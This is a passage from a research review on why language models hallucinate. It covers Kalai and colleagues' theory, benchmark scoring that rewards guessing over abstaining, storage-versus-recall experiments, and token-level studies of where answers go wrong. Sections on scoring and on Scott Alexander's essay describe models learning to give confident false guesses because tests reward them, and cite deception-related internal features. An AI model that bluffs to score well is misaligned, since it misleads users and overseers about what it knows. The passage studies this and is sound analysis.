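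These experiments support the predicted direction of the effect but do not show how large it is in current systems, which are far bigger and learn most of their facts from varied text during pretraining.

### Birthdays, spelling and book titles

The theory also predicts which subjects a base model will get wrong. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can learn it well. The names of capital cities follow no such pattern, but each appears many times, so very few are seen only once and the lower limit on the error rate is close to zero. The birthdays of people who are not famous follow no pattern and are rarely mentioned, and an obituary may be the only text that gives one.

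OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this with sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to separate cats from dogs if it has enough labelled pictures, but no algorithm, however advanced, could learn to work out a pet's birthday from its picture.

Book and article titles do not fit this pattern. Models are notorious for inventing them, even though few titles should appear only once in the training text, since authors and libraries list publications in many places. Kalai and colleagues say that their limit is only a minimum, so these inventions do not contradict it. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, and they class the inventions as errors due to a poor model.

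Letter counting belongs to the same class. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The task is harder than it looks because models receive text as tokens, which may be several letters long. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

The problem is easiest to see in a trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with the same probabilities, because both end in "out of". If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only possible endings, the model will be wrong at least half the time on average, no matter how much text it is trained on.

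The preprint lists further causes of error, such as false statements in the training text, problems that are too hard to compute, and questions unlike anything in training. The popular mistake in the invented question B is an example of a false statement in the training text. Because the theory allows so many causes, it can explain almost any error, which makes it hard to refute. Its most specific prediction is that the error rate for facts without a pattern follows from something researchers can count in the training text.

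### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

All this concerns base models. Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues agree that several post-training methods reduce hallucinations. But they argue that the tests developers use to compare models work against this.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If an answer has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores none. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains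 factual errors.

They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

The usual score counts only right answers, so it ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many false answers. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would give o4-mini a score of −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini a score of −4.8.

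Such scores plausibly shape models, since developers publish them and use them to choose between training methods. But Kalai and colleagues did not test this by training the same model under two scoring rules. GPT-5-mini also fits their argument poorly, because OpenAI released it even though it often abstained and scored lower as a result.

They propose to penalise wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and an abstention earns 0, then guessing earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than 0 only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when it is more than t likely to be right, a tester should therefore set

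L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. The preprint gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which does not follow from its formula. A tester can create the same incentive without penalties by giving t points for abstaining, where t is the threshold written as a fraction.

The most likely answers to the three invented questions, A, B and C, have probabilities of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.95. A model that treated these as its chances of being right would answer all three under ordinary scoring. With a penalty of 3, it would abstain on A and B but still give the false answer to C. It would give that answer even with a penalty of 9. Penalties change what a model does with its probabilities, so they help only where false answers have lower probabilities than true ones.

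Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school examinations. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about an acronym usually does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry. A model given the penalty can adjust to it, and a tester can check whether it does.

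### An experiment with four models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran the SimpleQA questions on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to see whether the scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. For each question, the model wrote two independent answers and judged whether they were consistent. If they were, the program kept the first answer; otherwise it abstained.

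The check should catch many invented answers because guesses tend to differ. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The check cannot catch a false answer that the model repeats, and on question C the model would give the same false answer both times in about 90% of runs.

The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The percentages of wrong answers follow from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

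| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

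Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question. When the rule was to guess every time, they instead had the model choose the better of the two answers. With the rule stated, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models at every penalty tested. At a penalty of 1, for example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.17.

The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of their answers were right, even though they had been told in the question that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit. Clear instructions alone therefore did not make these models abstain at the right times. The experiment shows how scoring can favour or discourage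 a safeguard in models that are already trained, but it does not show what training under a different rule would do.

### "Shameless guesses"

By April 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander had made a similar argument for general readers in the Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*. Alexander used to guess on multiple-choice tests at school because there was no penalty for a wrong answer. But when a test asked for a name he didn't know, he never wrote "John Smith" on the tiny chance that it was right. He also never made up whole essays, because in both cases the chance of a better grade was not worth the embarrassment.

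"AIs have no shame", he writes. They begin with random parameters and learn by guessing the next token trillions of times, and over so many attempts even wild guesses sometimes succeed. Always guessing is therefore the best strategy in training, and models keep doing it when they talk to users. He thinks the interesting question is why models sometimes do not hallucinate, and he credits post-training.

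Alexander also claims that models know their guesses are probably wrong when they make them. He cites research in which deception-related features inside a network became active while the model was hallucinating. He first planned to call the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends talked him out of it because the model is giving its best guess and has no better answer to hide. Alexander considers hallucination a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, because the model does what its training rewarded rather than what its developers wanted.

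The idea that training rewards guessing is wrong for the first stage of training. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a base model gives a probability to every token, rather than choosing one and then learning whether it was right. The penalty grows as the probability given to the actual token falls. A model that puts 0.90 on a wrong name has at most 0.10 left for the right one and is penalised for it. Wrong guesses go unpenalised only under the right-or-wrong scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. In the first stage, the penalty makes a model spread its probability for a birthday over many dates, and false birthdays appear once a program samples from those dates.

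Another reader doubted that models know when they are guessing. Brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when people report both with equal confidence, so a difference inside a network may not mean the model knows it is guessing. Alexander's main point does not depend on this, because rewarding guesses can teach a system to guess whether or not it is aware that it is guessing.

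### Agreement and disagreement with the one-process view

Kalai and colleagues agree with Quattrociocchi and colleagues that hallucination is a normal result of how people build language models, and that a base model learns from text without labels that mark statements as true or false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the theorem, Vempala (2025) even said that pretrained models "can't tell fact from fiction".

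But Kalai and colleagues do not attribute false statements to the random walk. Kalai and Vempala explain that a program that drew whole documents at once from the same distribution would produce the same false statements equally often. The preprint compares writing one token at a time with the way people speak one word at a time. Kalai and Vempala allow that writing token by token may cause extra errors in real networks, which have limited computing power and can start a sentence that has no true ending, but they do not think it is the statistical cause of false statements.

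On this view, invention comes from the data and the scoring, which can explain differences that the random walk alone cannot. For example, the program samples the name of a capital city and an obscure person's birthday in the same way, yet base models get the capital right far more often.

The sharpest disagreement is about whether hallucination is avoidable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard it as the default for any ungrounded model. Kalai and colleagues limit their theorem to base models and reply that a model can abstain. They describe a program that answers from a database and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates. In the talk, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero. A model that abstained like this would no longer match its training text, so δ would be large and the theorem would not rule out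 an error rate of zero.

When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that only right answers would earn credit and that it should guess if unsure, its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, while its share of right answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. Its parameters were the same in both tests, so the instruction determined whether most of its failures were false statements or "I don't know".

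To abstain at the right times, a model still needs some sign of which answers are likely to be false. Kalai and Vempala cite research that found such signs in models' probabilities and internal activations. They see no conflict with their theorem, because a good predictor would have to produce false sentences even if it could recognise them. OpenAI adds that recognising when to abstain can be easier for a small model than for a large one. A model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know" to every question in that language, while a model that has learned some has to judge its confidence on each question. Abstaining then helps only to the extent that those judgments are right.

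## The view that the model often holds the fact and fails to reach it

Real models do much worse than the ideal one that Kalai and colleagues describe, which reproduces every answer it has seen. Some researchers attribute many false answers to poor recall. They think the network has stored the fact but gives the true answer too little probability when a user asks for it.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Oasis's first gig, at a club called the Boardwalk. A model that cannot say which famous band played its first gig there may never have learned the fact. Or it may correctly answer "the Boardwalk" when asked where Oasis first played, in which case the fact is in its parameters and only one way of asking for it fails. An ordinary accuracy test records the same wrong answer in both cases.

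A model that lacks the fact can only guess, and needs more training text or a larger network. If the model has the fact but fails to produce it, the fault lies in how the network turns the question into probabilities, and rewording the question or using more computation may produce the right answer. In either case, the random draw seldom causes the error, except on questions like the invented question A, where greedy decoding would give the true answer.

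### Testing storage and recall separately

Nobody can look up a fact in a network's parameters, so Calderon and colleagues define storage by the model's behaviour. They built a test called WikiProfile, with ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers very probably use for training. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

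| What the questions test | Number | Form of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 2 | The Wikipedia passage up to the bassist's name, for the model to continue, and the same passage ending in a question |
| Recall, original direction | 2 | Who was the bassist? (in two wordings, without the passage) |
| Recall, reversed | 2 | Which band did Paterson form with the three others? (in two wordings) |
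| Recognition | 4 | The four recall questions with four answers to choose from |

Each model answered every question eight times at T = 1. The grade for a question is the share of answers that were right, leaving out any that were only partly right or impossible to judge. A fact counts as encoded if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions. It counts as known only if the grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions.

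Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking. They switched it off for the storage questions, because a model might otherwise work out the answer from other facts. They ran the recall questions both with and without it. They then used the results to sort every fact into one of five profiles. The percentage of facts in each profile is shown here for four of the 13 models.

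| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

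Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts, GPT-5 encoded 95%, and GPT-5.2, a later model, encoded 92%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Calderon and colleagues also give this range as 25 to 33%.

In the Gemma 3 family, recall improved with model size, though it remained poor. Of the facts each model had encoded, the share it could not recall directly fell from 94% in the smallest model to 53% in the largest. Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger adds to what it stores but does not necessarily improve recall, because encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But those figures don't account for the largest model having far more stored facts that it could fail to recall.

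These percentages are also not error rates for single questions. The definitions create part of the gap, because a fact counts as encoded after one success and as not known after one failure. GPT-5 passed the questions in the original direction for 83% of the facts it had encoded, so a user asking the more natural question would see fewer failures than the headline figure implies. A model may also fail a question even though the true answer is fairly probable. In question A the true answer has a probability of 0.40, so a model would get the required five right answers out of eight in only about 17% of tests.

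### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded most facts about obscure subjects but often could not directly recall them. They compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. The model had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It could directly recall 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Researchers have usually taken language models' higher error rate on obscure subjects as a sign that the models never learned the facts.

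Out of 100 rare facts, about 5 were missing and another 35 were stored but not directly recalled. For this model and this kind of fact, poor recall was much more common than missing knowledge.

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 passed the reversed questions for 74% of encoded facts, nine percentage points lower than in the original direction. Researchers call this the reversal curse. But when the models chose from four answers, reversed questions were easier than the original ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the link in both directions but cannot always use it to produce an answer, whereas some researchers attribute the curse to a failure to learn the link in both directions.

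If "Love and Money" is among the answer options, a model may be able to answer by using the link from the band to its bassist, Paterson, the direction in which Wikipedia states the fact. The result is therefore good evidence that the model stores the fact in some form, but weaker evidence that it has a separate link from Paterson to the band.

By contrast, changing the wording had no significant effect in Calderon and colleagues' 104 comparisons between questions phrased like Wikipedia and questions phrased like ordinary speech.

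### Right answers that never come up

A model may also be able to tell that an answer is right without ever giving it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this by having a model score many possible answers to the same question. For each question they formed every pair of a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and calculated

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

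If K is 1, every right answer scores above every wrong one. The score can come from the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or the probability of calling the answer correct when given both the question and the answer. It can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher average K than any score based on output probabilities.

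The researchers put about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers to each question, and the researchers added the reference answer if it had not come up. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model had the answer to, because a probe trained on a mixture might have learned to detect whether the model had the fact at all instead of which answer was right.

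One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 scored the answers as follows.

| Answer | True? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
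| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The example has eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability of generating an answer ranks the right answer above the wrong one in three pairs, the model's own judgment of correctness does so in five, and the probe does so in all eight. The example also shows that a model can give a false answer high probability while holding information that favours the true one.

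Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best score from output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Asking Llama to judge an answer revealed much of its information, even though it was unlikely to produce that answer itself.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never generated the reference answer, yet the probe scored it above every wrong answer. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that the model had generated no other wording of the right answer and that the reference answer had a probability below 0.01.

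An answer with probability p has a (1 − p)^1000 chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. For p = 0.003 this chance is about 5%, so an answer that never appears very likely has a probability below 0.3%.

This limits the claim that true and false statements both lie on likely paths. For these questions, every likely path ends in a false answer, so greedy decoding or a lower temperature would not help, as on the invented question C. The same is true of the other questions on which all the samples were wrong, but the model may lack those facts. Only about one in eight of the questions with no correct sample met the stricter test for hidden knowledge.

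A model may be able to produce a right answer even when that answer is very improbable. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models of similar size for right answers, then tested them on facts that the training had not covered. With greedy decoding, the trained models correctly answered 6 to 13% of the test questions that had produced no right answer in 128 samples before training. Some of this gain may come from better guessing. But when Yang and colleagues allowed 256 samples per question, the untrained models came much closer to the trained ones, which suggests that they could already reach many of the right answers, but only by very unlikely paths.

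### How thinking brings facts back

Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not directly recall, but only 5 to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 percentage points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5's gap between the two directions of questioning shrank from nine points to two.

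Thinking before answering can help a model recall a fact even when the question requires no reasoning, such as where a band first played. The added text changes the state of the random walk, and the true answer may be much more likely from the new state than directly after the question. The model can therefore be likely to reach an answer by a longer path even when no short path to it is likely.

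Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested why the extra text helps. They used three models whose thinking can be switched on and off, and counted how many questions each model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 samples. Thinking raised this number for all three models, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The advantage often widened as the number of samples grew, whereas it should have faded if thinking had only made fairly likely answers more likely.

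Part of the benefit of thinking does not depend on what the text says. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of difficult short questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length mattered and not just the switch to thinking mode. The network does more computation when it processes more tokens, and some of that computation apparently helps with recall. On these questions, the benefit declined once the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens, and filler never helped as much as real thinking.

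Recalling related facts also helped the model answer correctly. With thinking switched off, it named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal, but with thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then switched thinking off and gave the model the same list without the statement that contained the answer. It again answered correctly, but it failed when they gave it meaningless text of similar length instead.

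The model can also get the intermediate facts wrong. On the difficult questions, 41% of answers were right when all the checkable facts in the thinking were true, against 26% when at least one was false. Harder questions lead to more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. The wrong river name influenced the rest of the Braunschweig answer in a similar way.

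Thinking does not fully solve this problem. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four reasoning models and concluded that they do not by default reason in the way that best retrieves stored facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used questions for which sources document several different answers. The three strongest models gave at least one of these answers in more than 97% of cases, but they often left some out, and thinking did not consistently make their responses more complete.

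### Clues, easy facts and recognition

The 95 to 98% figure depends on treating a fact as stored if the model answers correctly after reading a Wikipedia passage. But a capable model might guess the answer from the passage, which has a median length of about 100 words. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing answers that were easy to guess and by switching off thinking. The smallest Gemma model provides a partial check, since it had the same passages and encoded only 14% of the facts. This suggests that not every fluent model can guess the answers from the passages, though a larger model may make better use of them. A better test would use passages about events after a model's training ended, because the model could only get those answers from clues in the passages.

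Testing models on facts from Wikipedia also makes storage look more complete than it would be for facts from elsewhere. Other websites copy Wikipedia's articles, so even a fact from a seldom-visited page may appear many times in the training text. A birthday that appears in a single obituary is less likely to be stored. Calderon and colleagues accept that their results may not extend beyond Wikipedia. The smaller models in *Inside-Out* often showed no sign of having the fact.

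The objection to the hidden-knowledge results is that recognising an answer is easier than producing it. A computer can check a password against a scrambled copy that it cannot turn back into the password. Similarly, a network might hold enough information to rank the right answer above a few wrong ones without holding that answer in a form it could write out. Gekhman and colleagues made the test harder by requiring the right answer to rank above every wrong answer sampled. But the samples contain only a small part of all possible answers, and for a question about someone's spouse they leave out nearly everyone alive.

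Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, raise doubts about the probes. They asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it output "yes" every time. A probe could tell the valid conclusions from the invalid ones, but the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" distinguished them nearly as well. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. When models wrote their own conclusions, a classifier given only simple features of the text, such as its length, did as well as the probes or better.

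These were logic puzzles, and many of the wrong conclusions were visibly incomplete, which is less of a problem when the answers are short names. *Inside-Out* also compared its probe with the model's own judgment of each answer and still found a gap. But the gap was small for Llama, which fits the suspicion that some "hidden" knowledge can be obtained from the model's output by asking in the right way.

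Evidence that doesn't rely on probes would be more convincing. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that training a model for a specialist field cut its score on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. The tests cover different facts, so the comparison is only suggestive. The thinking experiments are stronger evidence because the model has to produce the answer itself. It also has to do so in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), which supplies only the answer's first token.

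### Which errors each account explains

Some errors come from limits on learning rather than failed recall. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has nothing to recall, and Kalai and colleagues' estimate based on facts seen only once applies. Thinking should not help much with such questions, and it recovered few of the facts that Calderon and colleagues found no sign of in the models. Missing facts were also the main problem for the smallest Gemma model, even on Wikipedia.

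Failed recall can explain errors beyond the theorem's minimum, such as the invented book titles that Kalai and colleagues attribute to a poor model. A model that had stored a title but could not retrieve it from the question would be poor in this sense, although WikiProfile does not test that case directly.

The two accounts also suggest different remedies for mistakes about rare subjects. If Gemini 3 Pro's errors came mainly from missing facts, its developers would need to train it on more text about those subjects. But for rare facts on Wikipedia, they would gain more from improving its recall.

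Poor recall does not explain a popular mistake like the one in question B, because the network may have learned the false claim and recalled it perfectly.

A model rewarded for guessing can make a false statement instead of saying "I don't know", whether it never stored the fact or stored it and failed to recall it. But if the model has stored the fact, abstaining gives up an answer that more thinking might have recovered.

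## At what point an answer becomes false

An answer can become false at different points. The true answer may already have had almost no probability right after the prompt. The program may have drawn a false answer when the true one was about as likely. Or an early word that was not itself false may have led to a false answer many tokens later. Researchers can tell these cases apart by having the model continue many times from a given point in the finished text.

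### Resampling an answer token by token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied this method to every token of an answer. They first had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write one answer with greedy decoding. At each token they listed the other tokens that had been likely there, put each of them in its place, and had the model complete the text repeatedly. A second language model then picked out the final answer from each completed text. In simplified form, the probability of ending in answer a, measured at token t, is

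P(a at t) = sum over likely tokens w of P(w | text before t) × (share of completions after w that end in a)

Suppose a model is naming the British head of state and has written "The current year is". The next token is "2024" with probability 0.6, which always leads to King Charles, or "2021" with probability 0.4, which always leads to Queen Elizabeth. The probability of the right answer, King Charles, is then 0.6 before the model writes the year and either 1 or 0 afterward. The year is a forking token, meaning that replacing it with another likely token sharply changes the final answer.

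One of the real questions came from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The right answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer until token 34 of the model's reasoning. There the distribution over final answers collapsed, and the model went on to give the false answer Mia Sara. A reader who saw only the end of the text would have found a nearly certain answer and no sign that Robin Tunney had been more likely. Greedy decoding caused the error by taking the most likely token at step 34, although texts sampled from just before that point most often ended in the right answer.

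Some forks came at words that carry information, like the year. Others came at punctuation marks, spaces, or the choice between "that" and "who". The researchers concluded that models are often one token away from a very different answer.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues later found in *Forking Fast* (2026) that most of the small fluctuations in such measurements come from taking too few samples. If a model gives an answer 50% of the time, an estimate from 20 completions will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and one from 1,000 completions by 1.6. With hundreds of completions per token, the curves became smooth except at a few sharp jumps.

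This regularity also reduces the computation the method needs. The researchers' program finds the jumps and averages neighbouring tokens between them, which makes five completions per token about as informative as 25. The averaging did not help at the largest jumps. The researchers tested the program on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. In these tests, a few draws in a piece of reasoning nearly settled the answer, and most made little difference to it.

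### The first token of a short answer

A short factual answer leaves little room for the text to branch before the answer itself. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Jaewon Sok and colleagues tested how much depends on the answer's first token. They asked 16 open models questions from three English datasets, then repeated the questions and supplied the first token of the correct answer, leaving the model to write the rest. They excluded one-token answers, because the first token would have been the whole answer.

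The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of wrong answers, depending on the model. It corrected more than 40% for all but the three least accurate models. The table shows five of the 16 models.

| Model | Wrong without cue | Wrong answers that the cue corrected | Right answers that the cue spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 94% | 22% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 49% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33% | 45% | 5% |
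| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32% | 45% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25% | 47% | 4% |

The cue worked best when the model had already assigned the right token a reasonable probability. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors in which that token had ranked second to fifth, but under a third of those in which the token had ranked below the top thousand.

The effect depends on which token is supplied. A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 percentage points on average, and the stock opening "Given the question, my answer is:" made almost no difference. The researchers also gave two Llama models the most likely token that did not match the reference answer. This lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, whereas the right token raised it by 9 to 23. The models still answered 52% and 70% of the TriviaQA questions correctly after this non-matching token, so it must often have been possible to continue from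 it to a correct answer in different wording.

A more serious objection is that the right token gives away part of the answer. A person who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions that called for the same kind of answer, such as two cities. They tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer, and compared cases in which the model had assigned the two tokens about the same probability. They used only questions for which the model was unlikely to produce the right token.

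Four models changed their answers about equally often after either token, so a changed answer alone proves little. But in 60 to 67% of questions, against 50% by chance, they continued the right token with more certainty than the other. The hint alone can't explain this difference, because both tokens gave the same kind of hint. The difference suggests that the models had stored some link between the question and the true answer, even though they would hardly ever have started that answer themselves.

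When the two Llama models wrote out their reasoning 16 times without a cue, they reached the right answer at least once for 77% (8B) and 62% (70B) of the errors that the cue had corrected. Finding the right start automatically is harder. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and kept the best-scoring continuation, but this helped little because the model's confidence was usually higher for its own wrong start.

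A model can begin an answer with a right token and still get the answer wrong. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of the tokens that could begin the right answer. Across nine models, this total was at least 0.2 for 16 to 47% of the wrong answers. In about 80% of these cases, the greedy answer began with a fitting token and then went wrong, as when a model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith".

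In the remaining cases a competing token had the highest probability, sometimes because the right answer's probability was split between spellings. For St Basil's Cathedral, one model gave 0.244 to "Saint", 0.131 to "C" and 0.115 to "St", a total of 0.490. Greedy decoding still chose "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because its probability of 0.312 was higher than that of any other single token.

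The 80% figure is probably too high. Yeom and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it contained none of the accepted strings, and by this count Llama 3.1 70B got only 45% right. When Sok and colleagues had a language model grade the answers, Llama 3.1 70B scored 91% and 54% on the two question sets. A correct answer in unlisted wording will often begin with an expected token, so string matching would count it as an answer that started right and then went wrong.

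In longer texts too, the first token of a false passage shows the strongest sign of uncertainty, a finding that *On the Tip of the Tongue* cites from *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025).

### One prompt with true and false endings

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) looked for prompts that lead to both true and false text. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and 61 prompts, most designed to provoke false statements. Some were the start of a factual statement ("The capital of Myanmar is a city called"), some contained a false premise ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,"), and some mentioned things that do not exist, such as the Treaty of Borgovia. The model completed each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.7.

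For 27 prompts, at least two completions were true and at least two were false. The prompt about Myanmar produced the right capital, Naypyidaw, three times and a false answer such as Yangon 17 times. Nine other prompts produced false text all 20 times, and eight of those prompts were about invented things.

Akarlar argues that the first token sets the model on a true or a false path. Before that token was drawn, the next-token probabilities were identical across runs. Immediately afterwards, they differed clearly between true and false runs for 23 of 25 prompts. The probabilities had to be identical at first because all the runs had the same prompt. The later difference is also unsurprising, because runs with different first tokens have different texts to continue. Comparing two groups of true runs would show how much of the difference has to do with truth.

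In a second experiment, Akarlar copied the activations at one layer of the network from a false run into a true run at the same step, then let the model continue. At the most sensitive of the 28 layers, this turned 87.5% of true runs false. Copying in the other direction turned at most 33.3% of false runs true. Akarlar concludes that false paths are easy to enter and hard to leave.

Each of these percentages comes from only 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts, and picking the best of 28 layers favours lucky results. The averages over all layers were 68.5% and 16.0%. When Akarlar repeated the swap at layer 20, which had given the 87.5%, the figure fell to about 58%. Three measurements of the reverse swap at that layer gave 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2%.

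The asymmetry may also arise simply because true completions are rare for these prompts. When Akarlar resampled the prompts without swapping anything, only 10.4% of the completions were true. At that rate, almost any disturbance would make many true runs false or unclear but few false runs true. The published controls all measure how often false runs become true. A control for the opposite direction would copy activations from one true run into another and count how often the result became false.

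Akarlar also tested whether the outcome can be predicted before the first token. A probe used the network's activations at the end of the prompt to estimate what share of the 20 completions would be false. Its estimates correlated with the real shares at r = 0.776, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Most of that correlation came from recognising the type of prompt. Within a type, the correlation was −0.05 for invented things, −0.20 for false premises and +0.45 for factual prompts, and none of these differs reliably from zero. The activations could be used to predict that text about a nonexistent treaty was likely to be false, but they gave little indication of which capital the model would get wrong.

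### Whether paths fall into attractors

Akarlar calls false answers attractors. In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a process approaches from nearby and then stays in. Akarlar's description seems to contradict Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who deny that text generation has attractors for truth.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because they accept a "statistical attraction" towards likely text, as when a path reaches "Yangon" and continues with facts about Yangon. The answer the text leads to can settle while the text keeps growing, as it did after token 34 in the Robin Tunney example.

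Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, use similar language for paths through the layers of the network as it computes a single token, rather than paths along the text. They find a default state by averaging a model's activations for uninformative prompts such as "Hello". In their theory, later layers can pull the activations towards this state until the output hardly depends on the question.

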